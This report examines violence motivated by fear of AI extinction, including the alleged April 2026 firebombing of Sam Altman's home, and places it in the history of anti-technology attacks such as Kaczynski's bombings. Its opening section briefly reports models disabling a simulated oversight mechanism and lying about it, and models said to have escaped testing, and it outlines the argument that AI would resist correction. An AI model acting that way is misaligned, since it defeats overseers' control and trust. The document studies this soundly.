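# Preventing violence motivated by fear of AI catastrophe

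## What AI extinction fears are and how they relate to violence

Some people believe that advanced artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of killing all or nearly all humans. This belief is older than the AI industry. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about machines escaping human control. It reached a wide audience in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, advocates and online groups who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

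A very few people who voiced this fear have allegedly threatened or attacked AI developers, most prominently in the April 2026 attempt to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Almost everyone else who shares the fear writes papers, lobbies, marches or just worries.

### Why some researchers expect extinction

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across all cognitive tasks. Several companies are openly trying to build it. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

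1. A superintelligent system would pursue goals. Companies want systems that can carry a long project through to the end, and MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal.
2. Developers cannot reliably choose those goals. Training rewards behaviour, and a model can learn the wrong lesson from the rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, gives a small example: researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
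3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to reach after being switched off. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to resist correction and gather power. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical literature, call this the Problem of Power-Seeking.
4. A system far more capable than people might succeed. Humans could then die because they stood in its way, or because it took resources they need to live. Hatred of humans plays no part in the argument.

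Laboratory work gives some support to the second and third steps. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about doing so. The fourth step is a forecast. In February 2026 the same report judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own long enough to cause a real loss of control. That judgement soon became outdated. By the summer *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reported that internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped testing and hacked companies.

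Many experts still reject the conclusion. Some think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, while others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) disputes the idea of a runaway process in which AI designs ever better AI. He argues that existing systems improve against objectives that people supply, and that nobody has explained how such optimisation would produce new conceptual frameworks like those behind calculus or general relativity. The disagreement is largely about whether AI can keep improving itself without human ideas and whether people would get a clear warning before it was too late, and evidence from today's models cannot settle either question.

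### How widely people share the fear

Specialists' estimates vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That paper's own respondents, the self-selected audience of a Harvard event, gave an average of 50.5% before the speakers began. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon.

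Forecasters have given lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel survey from May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These experts' figure for extinction ought to be lower still, because extinction means killing everyone.

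A researcher can also take the risk seriously without ranking it first. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 7% named jobs and 11% named malicious use, the most common answer. The survey is a rough guide to current opinion because it was conducted in mid-2024 and fewer than one in twelve of those invited took part. Still, the low figure for existential risk is compatible with a median estimate of 5%.

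The subject broke through to the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. His post had drawn over 110 million views by the time Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Fortune, 2026). To a frightened reader, these statements are a different kind of evidence from a campaigner's leaflet because they come from inside a company building the technology.

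Three weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked US adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 38% answered "very", 35% answered "somewhat", and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Some of this concern may be a reaction to that month's news. A person who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-hundred chance could also sensibly be very concerned about it. The 73% total therefore overstates how many people hold the extinction-risk belief in the strict sense, though we can't tell from this question by how much.

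*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent US surveys, all with randomly recruited samples, and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then barely changed, and was 52% again in June 2026. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%.

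These American figures do not generalize well to other countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found more optimism than concern across 37 countries, with the high levels of worry in Western countries.

### Other grievances against AI

Extinction is only one of people's concerns about AI, and probably not the main one for most of them. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Job loss is a more immediate worry. Semafor reported a Bentley University and Gallup poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade and only 6% expected it to add any.

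Data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers, have drawn local opposition, partly on environmental grounds, and people protested against them across the United States in July 2026. In March, YouGov (2026) found that more Americans supported than opposed limits on the armed forces' use of AI tools. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that using AI to fight wars, track workers' performance and watch demonstrators feeds a belief that a technological oligarchy wants control over everyone. All these concerns involve distrust of the people in charge, and Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

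People oppose AI for a mixture of reasons, which makes an attacker's motives hard to identify. Someone who attacks a data centre may fear extinction, higher electricity bills, or both. Even groups that campaign mainly on extinction welcome people with other worries. PauseAI lists "diversity in risks, uniformity in desires" among its values, so a member may join over cybersecurity or democracy and never think much about superintelligence.

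### Radicalisation, extremism and terrorism

Scholars and governments dispute the meaning of all three words, and for AI the disputes have practical consequences.

Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to support or commit violence for a cause. Some writers use the word more broadly, for the adoption of any far-reaching political view. That definition includes everyone who comes to think that governments should halt advanced AI, so it does not help identify the dangerous cases. Even the narrow definition covers both supporting violence and committing it, and many people who support violence never come close to committing it.

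It can be unclear whether "extremism" describes a person's aims or their methods. The British government's 2024 definition covers ideologies based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's basic rights or to undermine liberal parliamentary democracy. A campaign for a treaty against superintelligence falls well outside that definition, however alarming its message. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mentions a movement that is harder to classify. Anti-Tech Revolution wants to dismantle the whole technological system, but by legal and non-violent means. Anti-technology extremism shares that radical aim but includes a willingness to use violence to achieve it.

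Terrorism usually means using or threatening violence to intimidate the public or coerce a government for a political, religious or ideological cause. The US federal definition of domestic terrorism covers only acts dangerous to human life, whereas the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 also covers serious damage to property. Sabotage of an empty building could therefore count as terrorism in the UK but as an ordinary crime in the US. A person who attacks an AI executive only to stop that executive's work, and not to frighten the public or influence the government, does not clearly fit either definition.

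The Lowy Institute commentary warns that blurring the line between violent extremism and ordinary criticism of technology harms both security policy and democratic debate. It also argues against securitisation, the habit of treating a political question mainly as a security threat.

### A ladder of opposition

It is more useful to sort opposition to AI by what people actually do. From the mildest to the most serious:

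1. Research and lobbying. ControlAI, a campaign group set up in 2023, persuaded members of both houses of the UK Parliament to sign a statement on AI's extinction risk.
2. Legal protest. PauseAI held its first demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.
3. Civil disobedience, which means openly breaking the law without violence in order to protest. In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.
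4. Property damage. The Luddites, skilled English textile workers of the early 19th century, broke machines after their attempts to win negotiation and regulation had failed.
5. Violence against people. The attempted firebombing of Altman's home belongs here, since a fire at a house endangers whoever is inside.

PauseAI is one of the two best-known protest groups. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. It wants a global halt to the development of the most advanced AI until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It has chapters in several countries and a separate US organisation under Holly Elmore. It forbids violence and rejects all law-breaking. Its supporters dislike the label "anti-AI" because the group uses AI tools and many of its members describe themselves as optimists about technology in general.

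Stop AI grew out of a dispute over this rule. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to take illegal direct action. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. They started their own group in 2024, and Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls it the most radical group it covers. Stop AI accepts that its protests may lead to arrest but commits itself to non-violence. In November 2025, Kirchner allegedly renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague. The group denounced him and alerted the authorities and AI companies. Its current leaders say they removed both founders in 2025.

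The ladder ranks acts, and people can skip rungs. Most activists stay where they started. A person's level of fear does not determine their place on the ladder. MIRI's leaders put the risk of extinction above 90% without government action, one of the highest estimates anywhere, and they have stayed on the bottom rung, writing papers and advocating for policy.

Fear alone is a very poor predictor of who will become violent. If Quinnipiac's figures are right, something like 100 million American adults are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but very few people have been accused of violence over it. Those few might differ in their circumstances, their mental health, the company they keep, or how they reason from a shared belief to a personal duty to act.

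Fellow activists, forum moderators, chatbot providers, AI labs and the police each see part of the life of someone who might turn to violence over AI, and may be able to influence them. The AI safety community's authority over people at its edges is doubtful, even though it looks like the obvious place to start. Stop AI protesters have disrupted an effective altruism conference and an event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists warning about AI risk. One of the group's best-known supporters, Emile Torres, is also among the AI safety community's harshest critics. A plea for restraint from a well-known safety researcher may not persuade someone who already sees that researcher as part of the problem.

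## Attacks and threats against AI targets since 2025

Establishing that someone attacked an AI company out of fear of human extinction requires evidence about that person, beyond their choice of target. In most of the recent cases, that evidence is weak or suggests another motive.

### A test for an extinction motive

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether extinction-risk belief motivated an act:

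1. **Statements.** Did the person give extinction as a reason, in their own words? Words from before the act are worth more than an explanation after arrest, when the person has a defence to think about. The original text is also worth more than a police summary of it.
2. **Target.** Would attacking this target make sense to someone who wanted to prevent extinction? An AI lab or its chief executive fits. A landlord doesn't.
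3. **Competing explanations.** Could another grievance, a private quarrel, an accident or mental illness explain the act just as well?

An act counts as motivated by fear of AI catastrophe if the person's statements and choice of target both point to a fear of extinction and no other motive explains the act better. The target alone isn't enough evidence, because someone who has lost a job to AI might choose the same building as someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

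Mental illness doesn't fit neatly under the third heading. Anger about electricity bills is a different reason for an attack than fear of extinction, but psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) may not be. A psychotic person can act on a belief that healthy people share, and the illness may explain why that person acted on it when others did not. Where the person's reason came from is therefore a separate question from why the person turned it into violence, and the test mainly addresses the first. The test also doesn't settle guilt, since a court may find that a defendant had a clear motive but was too ill to be held responsible.

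### The firebombing of Altman's home and the attempt on OpenAI's headquarters

Daniel Moreno-Gama was 20 at the time of the attack. He lived in Spring, a suburb of Houston, worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended community college. Prosecutors allege that he travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman.

In a sworn statement, FBI agent Villalobos (2026, *Criminal Complaint*) alleges that Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and he fled. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found more incendiary devices. Nobody was hurt at either place.

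Police also found a document in three parts. In the first, according to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to lead by example if he was going to urge others to kill. He listed people who appeared to be executives and board members of AI companies, and investors. The second part was about the risk AI poses to humanity and had a title that referred to "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived, telling him to take his survival as a divine sign and redeem himself. Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college on the day of the attack.

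In a complaint of this kind, an agent has to show a judge that there is probable cause for an arrest, and Villalobos wrote that the affidavit contained only the facts needed for that. The affidavit therefore gives a selective version of the prosecution's case and leaves out the suspect's medical history.

#### What he said before the attack

Some of the best evidence of motive came from journalists at Longview Investigations rather than the police. In January 2026 they noticed Moreno-Gama in Stop AI's group on Discord, a chat platform, asking whether talk of violence would get him banned. His username referred to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. When a reporter messaged him, he said he was interested in doing to technology executives what Luigi Mangione allegedly did to Brian Thompson, the health insurance executive shot dead in New York in 2024. He then agreed to a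 recorded interview.

In it he explained how he had come to the belief. He became interested in politics as a preteen through the videos of the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, later supported Bernie Sanders, and then found videos by AI safety advocates. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and the campaigners Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy. He said their arguments made sense to him and the other side mostly lacked good answers. He thought advanced AI would probably end the human race, and that people would band together to stop it if they knew what he knew.

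He was much less forthcoming about violence. Asked whether people should stop extinction by any means necessary, he paused for a long time and declined to comment. Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person would not make much difference. That answer did not address whether killing him would be wrong. He said he disagreed with what Mangione did, but found it interesting that so many people had excused it.

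The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) described an account in his name on the newsletter site Substack, with posts about AI risk, some of which mentioned human extinction. An FBI official said at the time that investigators still had work to do on that material. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*, his tone hardened in later posts and messages, including some in a Discord group linked to PauseAI. In the months before April, he was writing that the time had come to act. PauseAI said he had no formal role and condemned the attack.

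#### Planning and a possible accomplice

At a bail hearing in May, prosecutor Heather Trevisan said that Moreno-Gama had spent weeks preparing, and that he had rented a car, gotten a gun and driven from Texas (Courthouse News, *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). That much planning makes a sudden impulse less likely, but it does not rule out psychosis, since people can carefully plan to act on a delusion.

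Police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises records that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained. Two days before the attack, an unidentified young woman phoned his hotel to request a late checkout for him. He spent that night in Redding, in far northern California, and returned to San Francisco the next day. Authorities have not explained the trip. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a firearm in a hotel room registered to him.

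The phone call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because a friend who knew nothing about any plan could have made it. It is still a reason for caution about calling Moreno-Gama a lone actor, someone who plans and carries out an attack without direction from a group.

#### The charges and the defence

He faces two prosecutions. California has charged him with eight offences, including attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder. The second attempted murder count concerns a security guard at Altman's home, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison.

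One federal charge is for trying to destroy property with fire or explosives, and the other is for having an unregistered firearm, according to Courthouse News. The first carries five to 20 years in prison and the second up to ten. The "firearm" is an incendiary device, not the weapon from the hotel room. Federal law puts such devices in the same category as certain guns.

Neither of these is a terrorism charge. In a statement reproduced in HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026), Craig Missakian, the US attorney for the district, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an intention to change public policy or coerce officials. The document is ambiguous about that intention. Urging others to attack AI executives looks like an attempt to frighten an industry, but a person could also do it to remove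 the people building the technology.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, has focused on his mental state and the seriousness of what happened, and has not suggested another suspect or a different political motive. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported in April that she called the case "a property crime at best". Newsday (2026) quoted her attributing his actions to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm". His parents said he had never hurt anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems.

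In May, Ward told the court that he had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. She has also said that he has autism, a developmental condition distinct from psychosis. Trevisan complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report before handing it over. Ward replied that prosecutors were not entitled to more until 30 days before trial.

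Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, had rejected this account. Courthouse News quoted her describing someone who "understood what he believed his mission to be". Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but refused bail because he found clear and convincing evidence of danger to the public.

On 8 July the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that qualified him for diversion, in which a court suspends the prosecution while the defendant receives treatment and may later drop the charges. The defence had been seeking diversion in June, but according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), Ward said in July that she was not pursuing it for the time being. She also said that her client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving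 treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial. As of the July hearing neither prosecution had reached trial, and Moreno-Gama is presumed innocent.

#### Applying the test

If the allegations are true, this case meets the test. Moreno-Gama talked about extinction in January, posted about it repeatedly, and allegedly carried a document about it on the night of the attack. The January interview is especially useful because journalists recorded it more than two months before the attack, when no prosecution could have influenced his answers. His lawyer also accepts that AI worried him. Ward told reporters that Moreno-Gama had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI to humanity. The two sides largely agree about what he feared but disagree about why he acted and what he intended.

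The target fits too. A personal grudge against Altman would not explain a list of people from several AI companies.

Moreno-Gama's interest in Mangione suggests two other possible motives, resentment of rich executives or a wish for the same kind of following. These might have pushed him towards violence, but they don't explain why the executives on his list all worked in AI.

Psychosis is the more serious alternative explanation. In January, before the psychiatric treatment that Ward described, Moreno-Gama was already hinting at violence, yet the interviewer thought him "an earnest, cogent 19-year-old". But a remote conversation can't rule out illness, which can develop for months before anyone diagnoses it. Most plausibly, his belief about AI gave him his target and his reason, and illness may have made him more likely to act. The public evidence doesn't show whether he would have attacked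 anyone had he been well.

### Gunfire near Altman's home

Early on 12 April, two days after the firebombing, security staff at Altman's home heard a gunshot from a passing car. News reports quickly called it a second attack. Police used surveillance footage to trace the car, arrested a 25-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man, and seized three guns from a residence.

Police booked the suspects for negligent discharge of a firearm, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044*. In California, that offence means intentionally firing a gun in a grossly negligent way that could injure or kill someone, and it does not require an intended victim. The Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026) uses "targeting" in its headline but acknowledges that the police release mentioned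 neither Altman nor a motive.

Neither suspect in the shooting is known to have said anything about AI, so the incident fails the first step of the test. People fire guns from cars in American cities for many reasons, so the location and timing are suggestive but don't establish a motive. The shot would probably have made little news in front of another house. The booking alone is not enough evidence to call it an attack on Altman, let alone one motivated by fear of extinction, though a later court finding could change this assessment.

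### The shooting at an Indianapolis councillor's house

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired at the house of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis city-county council. Gibson woke shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April and found 13 bullet holes and a note reading "No Data Centers", as Fortune (2026) reported. He and his eight-year-old son, who was also at home, were not injured. The bullets struck a few steps from the table where the boy had played the day before.

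Gibson had recently backed a plan for a data centre in his district, which some residents opposed. CBS News reported that police believed the shooting was isolated and targeted, and that they had not identified a suspect. The FBI was helping investigate.

In this case there is at least a statement, assuming the gunman left the note. It concerns data centres and does not mention extinction. The target also suggests a local dispute. A city councillor can vote on a building in his district but has almost no influence over how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models, so someone determined to prevent superintelligence would have little reason to start with one. Residents near proposed data centres commonly complain about noise and higher power bills, and those grievances explain the choice of Gibson far better than a fear of superintelligence does.

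The note's author was more likely an angry neighbour than someone who opposes every data centre because data centres train advanced AI, but a three-word note is too short to rule out fear of extinction as a motive. The shooting is evidence that disputes about AI can turn violent even when the attacker does not fear human extinction. It was also more dangerous than the firebombing in one respect, because the bullets hit a house with a child inside.

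### Threats to Anthropic staff

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported threats against staff at Anthropic. Threats harm the people who receive them even if nobody carries them out, and a lab has to take them seriously before it knows who sent them or why.

The threats against Anthropic could be motivated by fear of human extinction, since the company builds some of the most capable AI models in the world. They could equally be motivated by anger about lost jobs, the military use of AI or something a chatbot said to the sender. A threat is also weaker evidence than an attack that a person is willing to use violence, since some people send threats only to frighten or vent. Unless a sender explains their reasons, a threat against an AI company shows little beyond hostility to the company, so the Anthropic threats belong among the unclear cases.

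### The Zizians

The Zizians are harder to classify because they have a real connection to fears about AI but almost none to the AI industry. They are a loose group around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe. LaSota became involved with the rationalists, a community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing and tries to reason more clearly about difficult questions. Many rationalists take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, and they overlap heavily with the AI safety community.

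LaSota soon fell out with its institutions. In 2019 LaSota and three others protested in masks and robes at a retreat organised by the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning. They accused the Center and MIRI of mistreating transgender women, among other things. LaSota's philosophy combined militant veganism with an idiosyncratic theory about the two halves of the brain. LaSota also used decision theory, the study of rational choice, to argue that a person should never give in to a threat, whatever the consequences.

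Six people have died in incidents linked to the group:

- In November 2022 tenants allegedly stabbed their landlord, Curtis Lind, in Vallejo, California. Lind survived and shot one of them dead.
- On the last day of 2022 someone shot a married couple in Pennsylvania. Their daughter was an associate of LaSota's.
- On 17 January 2025 someone killed Lind, who had been due to testify about the first attack. Prosecutors charged a man with his murder and alleged that he wanted to silence a witness.
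- Three days later a traffic stop in Vermont ended in a gunfight that killed David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and one of the two people in the car. Federal prosecutors charged the survivor over the agent's death.

In February 2025 police in Maryland arrested LaSota and two others. The initial charges included trespassing and weapons offences, and none of the killings.

Fear of AI explains very little of this violence. The victims were a landlord, a couple in Pennsylvania and a border agent. None of them was building advanced AI, and killing them could not have slowed its development. Several of the deaths also have ordinary explanations. Lind had been in a dispute with his tenants over rent, and his second attacker allegedly wanted to stop him testifying. Maland died during a traffic stop that no one in the car had arranged.

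Fear of AI plausibly had a more indirect influence. It helped bring LaSota to the Bay Area and into contact with some of the people who later became followers. A person who thinks the future is at stake may also find it easier to justify breaking ordinary rules. But a great many people passed through the same community, read the same essays and hurt nobody, so fear of AI does not explain why six people died. The group's isolation, its hostility to former friends and its rule about never yielding to threats are more closely connected to the violence than its views on superintelligence.

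### How many cases pass

Of these cases up to July 2026, only the April attack on Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters passes the test, and its facts remain allegations. The case shows that the danger is more than hypothetical, but one case is too few to estimate how often belief in extinction risk leads to violence or to tell whether the danger is rising.

The closest available count is of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centres. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton University group that tracks political violence, told reporters in April 2026 that it had recorded at least six such cases in a year. The count doesn't cover lab employees or show how many of the people responsible feared extinction.

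No public database yet counts threats and attacks against AI developers by motive. A useful one would include plots that police stopped and threats that companies handled privately, and would update each entry when a court reached a decision. Without one, the public tends to hear about cases with a famous target or a dramatic document, and a threatening message to a junior researcher may never be reported.

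The table leaves out Sam Kirchner's alleged assault on a fellow member of Stop AI. It also leaves out anarchist sabotage of data centres and power lines, which was motivated by a wider hostility to modern technology.

| Case | Target | Harm | Evidence for an extinction motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firebombing and attempted arson, San Francisco, 10 April 2026 | Sam Altman and OpenAI's headquarters | Fire damage to a gate; no injuries | Strong, if the allegations are true: an earlier interview, online posts and an alleged document. Illness may have contributed |
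| Gunfire, San Francisco, 12 April 2026 | Unclear; the shot came from a car near Altman's home | No reported injuries | None: no known statement about AI |
| Shooting, Indianapolis, 6 April 2026 | Ron Gibson, a local councillor | 13 bullet holes in an occupied house; no injuries | Weak: the note and the target point to a dispute over a data centre |
| Threats reported in July 2026 | Anthropic staff | Threats | Unclear: the target fits several grievances |
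| Deaths linked to the Zizians, 2022–2025 | A landlord, a couple and a Border Patrol agent | Six deaths, including two members of the group | Very weak: AI fears helped bring the group together, but the targets had no role in building advanced AI |

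## Bombings by opponents of modern technology

Attacks on technologists began long before the present fear of AI. Since the 1970s, people who reject modern technology as a whole have mailed bombs to scientists, shot an executive and cut off electricity to tens of thousands of homes. Some researchers list the April 2026 attack on Altman's home as part of that history. Whether it belongs there depends on what the earlier attackers believed. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, explained his beliefs at the greatest length.

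### Kaczynski's argument

Kaczynski was a gifted mathematician who entered Harvard at 16 and joined the faculty of the University of California, Berkeley, in 1967. He left two years later and built a cabin in the Montana woods, where he lived without electricity or plumbing.

Kaczynski explained his reasoning in a 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which The Washington Post (1995) printed under threat of further bombings. He defined freedom as control, alone or in a small group, over the life-and-death matters of one's own existence, such as food, shelter and defence, and he considered constitutional rights much less important. He also thought that people need goals that take real effort to reach. He argued that industrial society makes survival easy, so people turn to substitute goals, such as stamp collecting and most scientific research.

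From there he argued in four steps:

1. Technology forms one system. Modern medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, computing and a rich industrial economy, so people cannot keep the good parts and throw away the bad ones.
2. The system has to restrict freedom. Large-scale production only works if millions of people follow rules and accept the decisions of distant strangers. Kaczynski thought this would be true under any government, however well-meaning.
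3. Reform cannot stop this. Small changes fade, and nobody would carry through a change large enough to last, because it would disrupt too much. Laws lapse, while inventions stay. He compared freedom to a man whose stronger neighbour keeps demanding some of his land and each time settles for half of what he asked, until the weaker man has none left.
4. People must therefore destroy the whole system, preferably when economic and social crises have already weakened it.

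Kaczynski's argument depends mostly on the third step, which is very hard to test. He could dismiss any reform that worked as one that had not failed yet. He also believed that nobody can predict the results of a large social change. If that is true, he had little reason to be confident that a collapse would bring freedom instead of famine and rule by whoever had the most guns.

None of the four steps requires murder, either. Kaczynski wrote that a revolution need not involve an armed uprising. He said he killed people for publicity, because he expected that readers would otherwise ignore or soon forget his essay. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, drew on Kaczynski's journals and letters and found that killing troubled him so little partly because he saw nature as a violent struggle for survival and regarded a good deal of violence as a natural part of human life.

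### Victims and motives

Kaczynski mailed or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995. By the usual count, given in Smithsonian magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*, they killed three people and injured 23, although the federal appeals judgment *United States of America v. Theodore John Kaczynski* (Ninth Circuit, 2001) lists only nine injured. The dead were Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer shop; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive; and Gilbert Murray, a timber lobbyist. The survivors included a geneticist, the president of United Airlines, and David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist who lost the use of his right hand.

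The first step of the argument explains this range of targets. If all technology is one system, an advertising executive belongs to it as much as an engineer does. With such a broad enemy, Kaczynski was careless about which individuals he harmed. He said he chose Mosser because his firm had helped Exxon repair its image after an oil spill, but *Picture of Unabomber Begins to Emerge* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) reports that Mosser never worked on the spill. The bomb that killed Murray was intended for his predecessor, and another bomb injured a secretary at Vanderbilt University.

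In a letter to Gelernter two years after maiming him, Kaczynski wrote that progress in computing was inevitable only because people like Gelernter made it so. That is hard to reconcile with the manifesto, where he described societies as evolving beyond rational human control. Killing a researcher achieves very little if researchers are replaceable. If their choices do shape the future, persuasion or law might change those choices, so reform is not hopeless.

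Prosecutors doubted that Kaczynski had acted on political ideas. In a 1971 journal entry, he called his motive personal revenge and said he did not expect to accomplish anything. But as Fleming points out, he also wrote in that entry that he wanted revenge on the scientific and bureaucratic establishment for what it was doing to freedom. Fleming thinks Kaczynski's psychology may help explain why he became violent, while his ideology explains why he attacked scientists and executives instead of people he knew and disliked. The Moreno-Gama case raises the same two questions, about why people become violent and how they choose targets.

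### How publication led to his arrest

Kaczynski began writing to newspapers in 1993 and later offered to stop the bombings if the *Washington Post* or the *New York Times* printed his manifesto. When the *New York Times* printed a shorter letter from him in April 1995, several experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that the attention might encourage him to attack again. The FBI's director and the attorney general still approved publishing the manifesto, partly because they hoped a reader would recognise the author.

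Linda Patrik, who was married to Kaczynski's brother David, noticed that the manifesto resembled letters David had received. David read it, recognised the language and arguments, and spent months in anguish before going to the authorities. He gave the FBI a 23-page essay his brother had written in 1971, according to A&E. Agents arrested Kaczynski at his cabin on 3 April 1996 and found a live bomb inside, ready for mailing. David's decision may well have saved a life.

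According to Smithsonian magazine, the government had agreed with David not to seek the death penalty, but then sought it anyway. That is a poor precedent for anyone deciding whether to report a brother or a friend. Kaczynski could not bear his lawyers' plan to save his life by presenting him as mentally ill. A court-appointed psychiatrist diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia but found him competent to stand trial. Fleming sees little evidence of psychosis or delusions. In January 1998 Kaczynski pleaded guilty in exchange for his life and received four life sentences. He died in prison in 2023.

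### Kaczynski's readers

Publishing the manifesto led to the bomber's capture, but it also gave his ideas a very large audience. The manifesto has since appeared in more than a dozen languages. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, plagiarised it, and the gunman who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 quoted it, as ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* notes.

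Neither man adopted much of Kaczynski's argument. The Buffalo gunman excerpted his complaints about leftists. Kaczynski rejected racial supremacy and wrote an essay against ecofascism, which combines white nationalism with environmentalism. He thought nationalism speeds up technological competition and that pursuing any other cause distracts from destroying the technological system. A quotation from Kaczynski in an attacker's writings is therefore weak evidence that the attacker opposed technology.

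On 3 April 2026, police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome for allegedly preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Kaczynski. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes his views as anarcho-primitivist, meaning that he wanted a return to life before industry. He ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers, on which he allegedly encouraged attacks on major institutions and spread instructions for making weapons. The follower count is weak evidence of support for violence, since people follow accounts about nature and modern life for many reasons.

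### Individualists Tending Towards the Wild

Individualists Tending Towards the Wild (ITS), the group that copied Kaczynski's campaign most closely, appeared in Mexico in 2011. It credited him as an inspiration and sent bombs to scientists, especially those working on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Index on Censorship reported that in April 2011 a security guard lost an eye to a parcel bomb the group had sent to a nanotechnology scientist.

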